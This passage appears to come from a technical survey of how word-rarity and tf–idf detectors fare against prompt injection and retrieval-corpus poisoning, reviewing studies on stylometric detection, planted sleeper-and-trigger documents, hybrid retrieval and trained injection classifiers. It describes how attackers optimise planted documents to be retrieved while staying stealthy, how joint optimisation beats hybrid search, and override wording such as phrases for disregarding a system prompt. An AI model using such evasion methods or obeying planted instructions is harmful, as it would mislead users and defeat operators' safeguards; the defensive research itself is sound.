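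Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a version that kept only the words typical of spam. Added words had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 76 per cent of spam, because the discarded words had been useful evidence. In a harsher test, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data and padded every spam message. The three ordinary filters then caught less than 6 per cent of spam and the best divided one caught 74.3 per cent. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

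### Passages that don't match their surroundings

When a student pastes a paragraph into an essay, it usually keeps the original author's vocabulary, which may be more scholarly or plainer than the rest of the essay. Software can find the copy by matching text if the source is available. Intrinsic plagiarism detection handles cases where it isn't by comparing each passage with the rest of the document.

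One measure used for this is the average word frequency class. Suchomel and Brandejs (2015), in *Determining Window Size from Plagiarism Corpus for Stylometric Features*, define the class of a word w as

c(w) = ⌊log₂(f(w*) / f(w))⌋,

where f counts occurrences in a reference corpus, w* is the most frequent word there, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If the most frequent word occurs a million times, a word that occurs 900 times is in class 10 and one that occurs seven times is in class 17. Each step up the scale means a word about half as common. The score for a passage is the average class of its words, so it is almost the same thing as mean idf. The main differences are that it counts occurrences instead of documents and that the rounding makes it coarser.

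What distinguishes the plagiarism method from the screens in the travel example is the comparison it makes afterwards. Stein and Meyer zu Eissen (2007), in *Intrinsic Plagiarism Analysis with Meta Learning*, express each measure of style as a deviation from the document's own average:

(passage score − document score) / document score.

If an essay averages 6.0 and one passage averages 7.5, the deviation is 0.25. A botanical paper full of Latin names has a high average throughout, so no single paragraph stands out for containing them. An unsuitable reference corpus makes the whole document look strange, and comparing each passage with the document's own average removes some of that harm. It doesn't help with a list of Welsh railway stations in an otherwise plain travel guide, because the list does differ from the text around it.

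Many measures of style need several pages of text before they stabilize. Stein and Meyer zu Eissen report that, of three vocabulary measures they had examined, only the average word frequency class was reliable on short sections. But the sections whose style they plotted had about 400 words each, and Suchomel and Brandejs recommend windows of about 100 words. Both are several times longer than the 20-word passage hidden in the coastal guide.

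Detection results varied widely. Stein and Meyer zu Eissen cite earlier work of theirs in which a trained classifier combining some 20 measures reached precision and recall of about 80 per cent, provided it was given the plagiarised share of the document beforehand. An operator screening web pages wouldn't know that share. PAN's *Intrinsic Plagiarism Detection 2009* (2009) reports that the best of four entrants in that year's competition scored only 0.2462 on a combined measure of detection quality. The two tests used different measures and texts, so the gap doesn't show how much having the share in advance helped.

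Heavy copying causes another problem, because the copied passages shift the average they are compared against. Suchomel and Brandejs worked with 98 documents by semi-professional writers who had borrowed from many sources, and concluded that the word frequency class was poorly suited to these documents. The borrowed texts fell into too few classes to tell apart, with 40 per cent in class 5 alone. They thought the measure was better suited to finding a brilliant passage in an otherwise average seminar paper. A single injection in a long page is similar in that it barely moves the page's average, but its wording need not be unusual.

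### From plagiarism to indirect injection

In 2026 Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, an independent researcher, applied the same reasoning to indirect injection. An injected passage usually has a different author from the page around it, so a sudden change of style might reveal where the two meet. He calls the method stylometric discontinuity detection. It is the detector from *Beyond Pattern Matching* mentioned in the travel example, and it does not compute a rarity score.

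The detector reads 50-token windows, starting a new one every 25 tokens, and measures nine features in each. Three describe vocabulary: the share of function words such as "the" and "of", the share of distinct words that appear only once, and Yule's K, a statistic that rises as words are repeated. Another three are average word length, average sentence length and the density of certain punctuation marks. Two count capital letters and words written entirely in capitals. The last counts imperative verbs that appear on a short, fixed list of keywords attackers favour.

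It scales each feature to lie between 0 and 1, then divides the nine values by their total so that they sum to 1, like probabilities. For neighbouring windows with profiles P and Q, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q) / 2.

KL(P‖M), the sum of P × ln(P/M) over the nine features, measures how far P is from the average profile M. The result is zero for identical profiles and grows as they become more different. The detector flags a text if the divergence between any two neighbouring windows exceeds a threshold.

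Small changes in style have little effect on the result of this formula. If capital letters account for 5 per cent of the profile in one window and 30 per cent in the next, while the other features keep their proportions to one another, the divergence is 0.059. If the share rises only from 5 to 7 per cent, the divergence is 0.0009, less than a sixtieth as much. The formula therefore makes it easy to detect an injection with many capitals, but not one that is only slightly more formal than the rest of the page.

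Munirathinam tested the detector on 80 texts he generated himself, each at least 150 tokens long. He made 30 attacked texts by combining six templates, such as a financial report and a team e-mail, with five styles of injection, and 50 harmless ones from the same templates. A set of 26 pattern-matching detectors, which work like elaborate keyword lists, caught 24 of the 30 attacks without a false alarm, for an F1 of 0.889. Adding the stylometric detector raised the F1 to 1.000.

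The whole improvement therefore comes from six texts. Munirathinam attributes it to one of the five styles, a command in capital letters. Another new detector in the study, which matches wording against a library of known attacks, caught the same six. He also acknowledges that he knew what the detectors measured when he built the benchmark. The test in which the detector caught none of the 30 injections was his attempt at an independent one.

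The detector ignores texts under 100 tokens because its measurements are unstable at that length. Adding it changed none of the results on five public datasets made up mostly of shorter texts. A separate public collection of 2,108 poisoned tool results had a median length of about 20 tokens.

The benchmark also contained no human-written documents, and each of its harmless texts had a single author. Real web pages have many authors, since an article may share its page with reader comments, cookie notices, advertisements and a quoted press release. If each of these has its own style, a detector that looks for changes of author will find many on pages that nobody has attacked.

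### How much freedom the attacker has

The synonym attacks were detectable because the attackers had to start with an existing sentence and keep its meaning. For each common word, they could choose from only a handful of alternatives, most of them rarer. They could avoid rare words, but Mozes and colleagues found that the attacks succeeded less often when replacements had to be as frequent as the original words. Plagiarists also face a constraint, because rewriting a passage in the style of the essay takes much of the work that copying was meant to save.

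Someone writing an injection usually doesn't start from an existing sentence, so they aren't limited to synonyms for its words. The text has to make a model do something, but many wordings can serve that purpose, and a request to forward a file or recommend a hotel can use the same words as an ordinary e-mail from a colleague. Choosing common words may still weaken the attack if models follow the plainer version less often, which is a question for the experiments on reworded attacks.

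An injection that sends private data to a stranger generally has to contain a string that is rare in almost any corpus, such as the destination's web address or account number. Munirathinam's pattern-matching detectors, run on three public collections without the stylometric detector, caught about 99 per cent of attacks that tried to steal data and about 37 per cent of those whose instruction looked like a legitimate request. These detectors matched known patterns and did not score rarity, so the figures are only indirect evidence for a rarity screen. Such a screen would also have to avoid flagging harmless pages that contain web addresses and account numbers.

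## Poisoned documents in a security forum and in Wikipedia

The detectors in the last section all combined word frequency with something else. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested word frequency alone, using a keyword-anomaly score equal to the mean idf of a document's words. The test compared planted documents with genuine ones from a security forum and part of Wikipedia, and it appears to be the most direct published test of a rarity score against this kind of attack. The score did far better on Wikipedia, but the test was small and two of the paper's tables contradict each other.

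### Two collections and a pair of planted documents

The first collection holds 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. The second holds 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a dataset for fact-checking research.

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a store that an AI system searches, in order to change the system's answers. Each of Thornton's attacks used two documents, called the sleeper and the trigger. None of five language models produced malicious output after reading only the sleeper. The trigger delivered the harmful content. An automated search adjusted the wording of both documents so that their embeddings would be close to those of the attacker's target questions.

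To count as a success, an attack had to make the system retrieve both documents for a targeted question, which Thornton calls co-retrieval. The documents also had to be stealthy, meaning that the system retrieved them for less than 30 per cent of ordinary questions. Thornton describes that limit as deliberately generous and expects real systems to use one below 5 per cent.

The comparison uses nine attacks on each collection, spread over three scenarios, one of which concerns overriding a system's instructions. On the forum, four attacks achieved co-retrieval and six were stealthy, but only one met both criteria. On Wikipedia, all nine achieved co-retrieval but none was stealthy, because the planted documents also came up for ordinary questions.

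In a later run of 25 attacks on Wikipedia, all again achieved co-retrieval and none achieved stealth. Thornton attributes this to how unusual security vocabulary is in Wikipedia. The size of the collection may also have contributed. The code repository, Thornton's *Corpus-Dependent RAG Poisoning* (2025), shows that this run used a sample of only 2,000 articles, which left a planted document with fewer competitors for the top places.

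### Mean idf in each collection

The best F1 for mean idf was 0.400 on Wikipedia and 0.010 on the forum. These F1 values are hard to interpret on their own because planted documents were extremely scarce. The nine pairs amounted to 18 documents, or about 0.03 per cent of the forum. If the score caught all 18 on Wikipedia, an F1 of 0.400 would mean 54 false alarms among more than 96,000 articles, which is a good result. If it caught all 18 on the forum, an F1 of 0.010 would mean about 3,560 false alarms, or one harmless document in 19. Planted documents made up a slightly larger share of the forum than of Wikipedia, so scarcity does not explain the difference.

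Thornton's explanation is that the words used in an attack are already common in a technical collection. Security terms are rare in Wikipedia but common in the forum, so the same document stands out in Wikipedia but not in the forum. The passage in the coastal guide showed the same effect when the travel company changed its reference corpus.

The good result on Wikipedia may be due more to the planted documents' subject than to their purpose. A genuine article on password cracking would share much of their vocabulary and probably score high too. A planted biography of an actor, written to spread a false claim, would use the same words as thousands of real biographies. The F1 of 0.400 is evidence that mean idf can find a security document among encyclopedia articles, but an operator should expect a lower F1 if attackers write about other subjects.

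### Detectors that use embeddings or search results

Thornton compared mean idf with three other measures, none of which is a rarity score.

| Measure | Best F1, Wikipedia | Best F1, forum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean idf | 0.400 | 0.010 | 40 |
| Embedding distance | 0.182 | 0.014 | 13 |
| Clustering | 0.182 | 0.003 | about 60 |
| Query pattern | 0.632 | 0.171 | 3.7 |

Embedding distance flags a document whose embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, is unusually far from the others. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) uses a version of this as one of five signals, measuring how far each retrieved document's embedding is from the average of its batch. This signal does not score individual words, but it had the same trouble on the security forum as mean idf, presumably because a planted document about security covers much the same subject as the documents around it.

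Planted documents are also hard to isolate by embedding because the attacker needs them to lie near the question, where the relevant genuine documents are. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that a classifier relying on embeddings alone may therefore misjudge planted and genuine documents alike. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) tested a trained detector that separated planted documents perfectly from typical ones (AUC 1.0) but performed at about chance when comparing them with genuine uploads on equally niche subjects (AUC 0.46).

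Clustering looks for suspicious groups in the retrieval results. *CleanBase* (2026) applies a related idea to embeddings and finds that planted documents aimed at the same question form tight clusters, while harmless ones are more scattered. This approach depends on an attacker planting several similar documents. Thornton's attacks used two documents with different purposes, so a clustering method had little to find.

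Thornton's query pattern differential compares how often the system retrieves a document for sensitive questions with how often it retrieves it for ordinary ones. The example in Thornton's repository uses 20 sensitive questions, 100 ordinary ones and a threshold of 0.2. Suppose the system retrieves a planted document for 12 of the 20 sensitive questions and 5 of the 100 ordinary ones. If the measure is the difference between the two rates, the document scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the screen flags it. A popular beginner's guide retrieved for 30 per cent of both kinds of question scores zero.

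This measure depends less on vocabulary because it tests how documents are retrieved. A planted document has no effect unless the system retrieves it for the targeted questions, whether its words are rare or common in the collection. The rarity of its words is a side effect of its subject and can disappear when the collection changes. The F1 still fell from 0.632 to 0.171 on the forum, where a genuine answer about one narrow security problem also comes up for sensitive questions and hardly any others.

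The measure also takes more work to run, because the operator has to guess which questions attackers will target and then run all 120 searches against the store. The measure can't assess a page that an agent opens once and never stores, which is how the travel assistant reads the coastal guide. Thornton says the two F1 scores came from "optimistic thresholding", so a threshold chosen before seeing the attacks would probably give lower scores.

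Cisco's *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* describes another way to detect planted documents. Its tool flags documents retrieved suspiciously often across unrelated queries, as Thornton's were on Wikipedia. The tool compares how often each document is retrieved with the median instead of the mean, because a large number of planted documents would raise the mean and make each one look less unusual.

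Another approach is to monitor how a language model responds to the documents. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, had a model summarise sets of retrieved documents and flagged any set whose summary, internal activations or uncertainty differed sharply from those for known good sets. Like a rarity score, this needs no labelled attacks. It caught 2,010 of the 2,496 sets that contained a planted document (80.5 per cent). But Levi had at most ten good sets per question to compare against and left a full measurement of false positives to later work, so we can't tell much from the recall about how usable the detector would be.

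### Two tables that disagree

Thornton also reports recall at fixed false-positive rates for two of the measures.

| Measure | Collection | False-positive rate | Alerts per day | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean idf | Forum | 0.1% | 68 | 66.7% |
| Mean idf | Wikipedia | 0.1% | 97 | 100% |
| Query pattern | Forum | 0.01% | 6.8 | 16.7% |
| Query pattern | Wikipedia | 0.01% | 9.7 | 66.7% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.010, because a detector that catches two thirds of the attacks and flags only one harmless document in a thousand performs well, even on the forum.

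The alert counts match the sizes of the collections. One in a thousand of the forum's 67,941 documents is 67.9, and one in a thousand of the 96,561 Wikipedia articles is 96.6. The alerts therefore look like the false alarms from screening every document once a day. On that reading, F1 can be calculated as

F1 = 2 × caught / (planted + flagged).

The smallest set of planted documents that allows a recall of 66.7 per cent is three, with two caught. The screen would then flag 70 documents, and F1 would be 4 / (3 + 70) = 0.055. A larger set gives a higher F1. With 18 planted documents and 12 caught, it would be 24 / (18 + 80) = 0.245. Since 0.010 is supposed to be the best F1 at any threshold, it should be at least as high as the F1 at this one. It is at least five times too low, and about 25 times too low if there were 18 planted documents.

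The query-pattern results narrow the range. A recall of 16.7 per cent is one in six, so if both measures were tested on the same attacks, there were at least six planted documents, and the F1 for mean idf must be at least 0.103. The query-pattern measure has a milder version of the same problem. With 18 planted documents, its F1 on the forum would be 0.216, which is above the published best of 0.171. With six, it would be 0.145, which doesn't conflict with the published figure. The Wikipedia figures are consistent with either number of documents.

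Thornton describes the forum's ROC curve for mean idf as close to random, which raises the same difficulty. An ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and a random one would have an AUC near 0.5. But mean idf already has 66.7 per cent recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and recall can't fall as the threshold loosens, so its AUC must be at least 0.67.

The rates may count retrievals rather than documents. In the text, Thornton describes a rate of 0.01 per cent as one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, and a popular document can be retrieved many times. But the forum system would then have to make almost exactly 67,941 retrievals a day to produce 68 alerts, which would be a strange coincidence. The two tables may also come from different sets of attacks or different thresholds.

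The released files don't resolve this question. The listing in Thornton's repository includes a program for the keyword score and results for the tests on language models and the later attacks, but no file of detection results. The instructions for reproducing the detection tests name a script that isn't in the listing.

The published tables conflict on whether mean idf was almost useless or moderately good on the forum. Even by the better figure, it raised 68 false alarms while catching 12 planted documents, or nearly six false alarms for each document caught. The score worked better on Wikipedia in both tables, so the finding that the collection matters holds whichever table is right.

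### Few trials, and attacks that made no effort to look ordinary

Thornton presents the detection results as exploratory and secondary to the work on retrieval. Nine trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Six of the nine attacks on the forum were stealthy, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 88 per cent.

There are also only two collections, and they differ in size, format and style as well as subject. General collections are not always easier to defend. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, embedding-based screening let through 89.9 per cent of single planted documents on a general web collection, compared with 50.6 per cent on the main one. The paper attributes this to broad collections having more sparsely occupied regions of meaning where a planted document can sit. Those screens measured embeddings, so the result doesn't contradict Thornton's on vocabulary,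 but neither result is enough to conclude that general text is safer.

The attackers used an automated search to get their documents retrieved, so they had no reason to choose words that were common in the collection. One of Thornton's tests did alter the vocabulary, by adding keywords to planted documents in 25 configurations. The keywords set off anomaly detection once they made up 5 per cent or more of a document. This test covers attackers who become more conspicuous, and a rarity score should do well against them.

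In a small case study, Thornton tried three attacks on 156,777 technical documents from a network security company. Versions written for a generic security collection were never retrieved, while versions adapted to the company's own documents ranked first or second every time. The result can't be attributed to vocabulary alone, because the unadapted attacks were also optimised for a different embedding model. The study didn't test detection, so it doesn't show whether mean idf would have caught the adapted versions.

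Other tests show that detection depends strongly on how researchers build the planted documents. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences and confirmed that in eight of them the planted passages contained the target question word for word. When they deleted only that question from the passages in one widely used set, the system still retrieved 93 per cent of the passages, but a published filter's miss rate rose from 19.1 to 76.3 per cent.

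Kumar and Sahaym also tested a related score, a perplexity threshold, which flags text that a small language model predicts poorly. It missed 6.2 per cent of the planted passages they generated for a medical collection, but all of the passages released with PoisonedRAG, the attack behind the widely used set. The medical passages came from a template and the others were fluent text, so a detector's score on one set barely predicted its score on the other. Perplexity, like mean idf, is an average over words, so padding passages with genuine prose diluted it in the same way.

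Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. Thornton gives these rates for two measures, which exposes the contradiction between the tables. Kumar and Sahaym show why the omission matters. After one change to the planted medical documents, their detector still ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.953, but at its fixed threshold it went from missing none of them to missing 98.6 per cent.

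The attack also differs from a hidden instruction in a web page because Thornton planted whole documents, so nearly every word in the average came from the attacker. The passage in the coastal guide, by contrast, barely moved its page's average. Although one of the three scenarios is about overriding instructions, attacks are easiest to detect with mean idf when the attacker controls the whole document. The score would probably do worse on a genuine page with one planted paragraph, even with Wikipedia as the reference corpus.

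### Mixing keyword search with embedding search

Thornton mainly recommends changing how the system searches, so that planted documents don't reach the model. Models often act on planted documents that do reach them. In 15 scenarios with the planted documents already in the input, the attack succeeded 7 times against GPT-5.3, 9 times against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 times against Llama 4.

Search methods fall into two families, as *GuardRAG* (2026) explains. Sparse retrieval matches words, using tf–idf or a refinement of it called BM25. Dense retrieval compares embeddings. Hybrid retrieval combines the two, and Thornton's version weights them with a number α:

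score = α × embedding similarity + (1 − α) × BM25 score.

The test used 50 attacks on the forum and counted co-retrieval only if both documents reached the top five results. With embeddings alone (α = 1), 19 of the 50 attacks (38 per cent) achieved co-retrieval. With α at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, none did. The automated search had produced documents that were close in meaning to the targeted questions but shared too few of their words to rank highly in a keyword search. BM25 uses idf to give rare words more weight, so idf is useful here in the role it was designed for.

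The protection weakened when the attackers optimised for both kinds of search. All 25 of these joint attacks achieved co-retrieval at every setting. Their overall success, which also requires stealth, was 20 per cent at α = 0.7, 36 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 0.3.

Thornton compares these figures with the original 38 per cent and concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks significantly harder. But the 38 per cent measures co-retrieval alone, and only 3 of the 50 original attacks (6 per cent) were also stealthy. When both are required, the joint attacks succeeded more often against hybrid retrieval than the simpler attacks did against embeddings. Since joint attacks weren't tested on embeddings alone, the experiment can't show how much hybrid retrieval hinders an attacker who prepares for it. The results are also hard to reconcile with Thornton's advice to set α at 0.5 or lower,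 because a setting of 0.7 stopped the simpler attacks just as completely and let through the fewest joint ones.

A planted document can match keywords without any optimisation if it copies the question. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted such documents in two scientific and medical collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, searched with a hybrid method. One planted document per question reached the top ten for every question in SciFact and for 88.9 per cent in NFCorpus. An attacker may not need the exact question. On long SciFact questions, five planted documents containing two randomly chosen terms from the question reached the top ten 39.5 per cent of the time. With four terms, the figure was 89.5 per cent. The study did not test whether a model would follow the documents once they were retrieved.

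Sung and colleagues then tried to filter out such documents with idf, using it in almost the opposite way to a rarity score. Their filter calculates what share of the question's total idf comes from words that appear in the document, and rejects the document if that share is too high. A threshold of 0.95 removed every planted document that copied the whole question. It also lowered a standard measure of ranking quality for clean searches, which fell slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. Many NFCorpus questions have only two or three distinctive words, and a good answer naturally contains all of them.

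The same threshold worked poorly against documents containing only four of the question's terms, which still reached the top ten for 78.0 per cent of SciFact questions. Lowering it to 0.40 cut that to 5.3 per cent, but ranking quality for clean searches fell sharply to 0.082, and no single threshold suited both collections.

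## Trained tf–idf filters on user messages

Trained tf–idf classifiers learn from labelled attacks, so experiments with them show how well wording distinguishes attacks from harmless text, but not how well rarity works by itself. Most of these experiments use short chat prompts, without the long page of harmless text that diluted the attack in the coastal guide.

The usual learning procedure, logistic regression, gives each message a score p between 0 and 1:

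p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + Σ w × x.

Here x is the tf–idf value of a word or word pair in the message, w is the weight the model learned for it, and b is a constant. A z of 0 gives a p of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives a p of 0.88. The filter flags the message when p passes a threshold.

### One small classifier, four test sets

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a tf–idf classifier on only 694 prompts, of which 504 were attacks. It used up to 20,000 features, each a single word or a pair of neighbouring words. The prompts came from three public collections: AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a set of injections from Deepset. Many of the attacks in AdvBench and JailbreakBench ask for something harmful without trying to override the model's instructions, so the classifier partly learned to recognise dangerous subjects.

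Akinrele and Gowda chose the threshold on another 149 prompts. They then tested the classifier on 149 new prompts from the same collections and on three outside sets. They repeated the procedure with three random splits of the training material and averaged the results. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts.

| Test set | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Macro-F1 | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
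|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as training | 109 | 40 | 0.595 | 0.896 | 27.6% |
| Broad outside set | 384 requests for harmful content | 384 everyday tasks | 0.496 | 0.673 | 11.1% |
| Deceptive harmless prompts | 339 injections | 339 prompts with suspicious words | 0.808 | 0.923 | 23.2% |
| Standard injection set | 1,993 injections | 1,993 ordinary prompts | 0.673 | 0.743 | 3.8% |

The macro-F1 of 0.595 on familiar material is surprisingly low. An AUC of 0.896 means the classifier usually ranked attacks above harmless prompts, but at the chosen threshold it classified only 60 per cent of prompts correctly. Flagging every prompt would have been correct 73 per cent of the time, because 109 of the 149 were attacks. The threshold was probably poorly chosen, since Akinrele and Gowda had only 41 harmless prompts to choose it with.

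The last column matters more to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. Its figures are optimistic, because the thresholds come from each test set's own results, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. The 27.6 per cent is especially unreliable. One per cent of 40 harmless prompts is less than one prompt, so the result depends on the one or two highest scores among the harmless prompts. Its standard deviation across the three runs was 23 percentage points.

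The standard injection set gives a more reliable estimate of recall because it has 1,993 harmless prompts, but the estimate is much lower, at 3.8 per cent. If the filter screened 20 attacks and 980 harmless messages, it would catch less than one attack on average and raise about ten false alarms. Allowing a false-positive rate of 10 per cent would increase recall only to 27.7 per cent.

### NotInject, and why the ranking changes

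The deceptive harmless prompts come from NotInject, a test set that Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built to measure how often detectors flag a harmless prompt because of a few suspicious words. They ranked the words in a collection of attacks by frequency, did the same for a collection of harmless prompts, and computed for each word w

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is its rank among the harmless prompts and R_m its rank among the attacks. A word that came 2,000th in the harmless prompts and 50th in the attacks would have a difference of 1,950. A large difference marks a word as typical of attacks, however common it is in general English, so it is closer to a trained classifier's weight than to an idf value.

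Three human evaluators and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, then removed words not particularly connected with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. The model used these to write 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. Li and Liu checked them all by hand. About a quarter are multilingual, and the rest are everyday questions, technical queries and requests for creative writing. Li and Liu acknowledge that the set may not represent specialist fields such as healthcare and finance.

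Many detectors of the time did badly on NotInject. Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99 per cent of the prompts, and ProtectAI v2, the best of the open-source injection detectors in the comparison, flagged 43 per cent. Newer filters mostly do better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts, and Qwen3Guard flagged only 3.5 per cent of those with three trigger words. Granite was more sensitive to the number of trigger words, flagging 1.8 per cent of prompts with one and 10.6 per cent of those with three. A filter can also score well on NotInject by flagging very little. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.3 per cent of the prompts in Li and Liu's test but caught only 28 per cent of attacks.

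Akinrele and Gowda's simple tf–idf classifier did better on this material than RoBERTa and DeBERTa, the two language models they trained on the same 694 prompts. The table gives macro-F1 for all three and for a version of the tf–idf classifier with extra hand-written features.

| Test set | tf–idf | tf–idf with attack-phrase flags | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as training | 0.595 | 0.642 | 0.954 | 0.935 |
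| Broad outside set | 0.496 | 0.563 | 0.748 | 0.753 |
| Deceptive harmless prompts | 0.808 | 0.621 | 0.636 | 0.731 |
| Standard injection set | 0.673 | 0.589 | 0.643 | 0.637 |

The ranking changes because the test sets differ in how much the words alone reveal. In the broad set, requests for help with a crime and with a recipe may both begin with "explain" or "write". The nouns that distinguish them may not have appeared in any of the 694 training prompts, in which case tf–idf has no weight for them. RoBERTa and DeBERTa had already learned something about those nouns from their original training on a large body of text.

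In the set with NotInject, the attacks often openly tell the model to set aside its instructions. Such an attack probably contains several suspicious words and word pairs, which all add to its score, whereas a NotInject prompt has at most three trigger words among many ordinary ones. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the tf–idf result to regularities of this kind in the dataset and don't expect it to generalise. The tf–idf filter's lead also depends on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, DeBERTa caught 35.2 per cent of the attacks and tf–idf caught 23.2 per cent, though DeBERTa's figure varied widely between runs.

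The attack-phrase flags are yes-or-no features for signs such as override language, mentions of a system prompt and instructions to take on a new role. They helped on familiar material and on the broad set, but on the deceptive prompts they cut macro-F1 from 0.808 to 0.621 and recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate from 23.2 to 1.1 per cent. A likely reason is that a flag concentrates the evidence in one feature. If training gives that feature a large weight, a harmless prompt that triggers it gets the whole weight. The macro-F1 with flags had a standard deviation of 0.158 over the three runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The AUC varied less across runs and fell from 0.923 to 0.778.

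LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf security toolkit whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI v2, showed the same dependence on the test set. When Akinrele and Gowda ran it on the standard injection set, its macro-F1 was 0.724, close to the best of their own models. On the set with NotInject, its macro-F1 was 0.454, and it caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

### Harmless questions about security

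In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a similar tf–idf classifier on a much larger set of 27,093 prompts, about half of them attacks. On 3,918 held-out prompts of the same kind, it had an F1 of 0.966 and a false-positive rate of 5.1 per cent. It did better on the test prompts that GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased from a limited stock of attacks and templates, with an F1 of 0.996, compared with 0.947 on the rest.

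The classifier did much worse on harmless prompts about security. Shire and Kim collected 872 of these from three public sets of chatbot conversations and instructions, choosing prompts that touched on subjects such as security, system prompts and how to instruct a model. They wrote another 600 themselves, including security lessons, analyses of attacks and role-play. The labels appear sound, since one annotator confirmed 197 of a sample of 200 as harmless and a second, working blind, agreed on all but one.

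| Detector | False positives, ordinary test prompts | False positives, 872 public prompts | False positives, 600 purpose-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| tf–idf | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

The weakness isn't confined to tf–idf. DistilBERT and DeBERTa, two language models that Shire and Kim trained on the same data, also had it, as did a fixed keyword list. The list caught only 3.5 per cent of the attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9 per cent of the 1,472 harmless security prompts. Shire and Kim selected these prompts for their subject, so the false-alarm rates don't predict how many messages a filter would block at a shop or a bank. They are more relevant to a help desk for programmers or a chatbot that teaches computer security.

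Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds, but none gave any of the three detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test and a false-positive rate of at most 10 per cent on the 872 public prompts. With F1 kept at 0.95, the lowest false-positive rates were 24.1 per cent for tf–idf, 27.7 per cent for DistilBERT and 22.6 per cent for DeBERTa.

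To reach the minimum F1 of 0.95, a filter must catch at least 90.5 per cent of attacks even if it raises no false alarms in the main test, which leaves little room to raise the threshold. An operator who accepts more missed attacks can flag fewer harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector, which Shire and Kim ran without retraining, had an F1 of 0.904 on the main test. It flagged only 8.3 per cent of the 872 public prompts but 41 per cent of the purpose-written ones, so its advantage depended heavily on which harmless prompts it received.

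Shire and Kim also tested the tf–idf classifier on 250 harmless texts from each of four specialist fields. It flagged 25.2 per cent of the legal texts, which came from European Court of Human Rights cases, but only 1.2 per cent of the financial texts, 0.4 per cent of those about code and none of the medical ones. It still caught 96.8 per cent of the attacks phrased in legal language, so the problem with unfamiliar material was almost entirely false alarms.

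Changing the format of a harmless prompt had an even larger effect. Shire and Kim made three versions of each of 333 harmless security prompts by wrapping it in JSON (a format programs use to exchange data), surrounding it with other text or adding an official-looking prefix. The tf–idf classifier flagged 79.2 per cent of these versions. Agents often handle text formatted in these ways, although nobody knows how closely the examples resemble real traffic.

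Shire and Kim tested the classifier on 405 attacks with disguised spellings, in which digits replaced letters, letters from other alphabets replaced similar-looking ones, or invisible characters split up words. It caught 96.5 per cent of them. But its training data contained the same three kinds of disguise, so it could have learned many of the altered spellings as ordinary features. The result doesn't show how well it would detect other kinds of disguise.

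### The words behind the score

A tf–idf classifier is easy to inspect because its weights can be read directly. Among the words related to security or instructions, Shire and Kim found the largest weights on "tool" (5.88), "internal" (5.83), "disregard" (5.18), "system" (5.11) and "guidelines" (5.03). "Directives", "instructions", "context", "concealed" and "hidden" followed, with weights from 4.86 down to 4.06.

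For example, if "disregard" has a tf–idf value of 0.3 in a message, it adds 1.55 to z, which is enough to raise p from 0.30 to 0.67. That is above Shire and Kim's threshold of 0.518, so adding that word alone would get the message flagged.

The same words are common in harmless text about security. Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 198 of the 872 public prompts (22.7 per cent), and terms such as "system", "tool" and "context" appeared in 39.2 per cent. One harmless question, about why a stock phrase for disregarding the system prompt would be risky in a legal research tool, contains three of the heavily weighted words and scored 0.717. A request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking scored 0.850. The filter would have blocked both messages, although their senders were trying to prevent an attack.

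The largest weights in the model, however, belonged to common words such as "and", "the" and "you". A rarity score would give these words almost no weight, but Shire and Kim used the software library scikit-learn, which adds 1 to every idf by default, so common words still count in their classifier.

Words like "and" and "the" have nothing to do with security, so their weights probably reflect a difference in style between the sources. The harmless training prompts were mostly rewritten tasks and questions from public instruction sets, while the largest group of attacks came from a collection of messages aimed at chatbots. If the attacks contained more continuous prose, these words would help the classifier identify them in this dataset but cause errors on other text. This might partly explain the false alarms on legal texts, which are also continuous prose, but Shire and Kim did not publish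 the weights behind those errors.

### Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data

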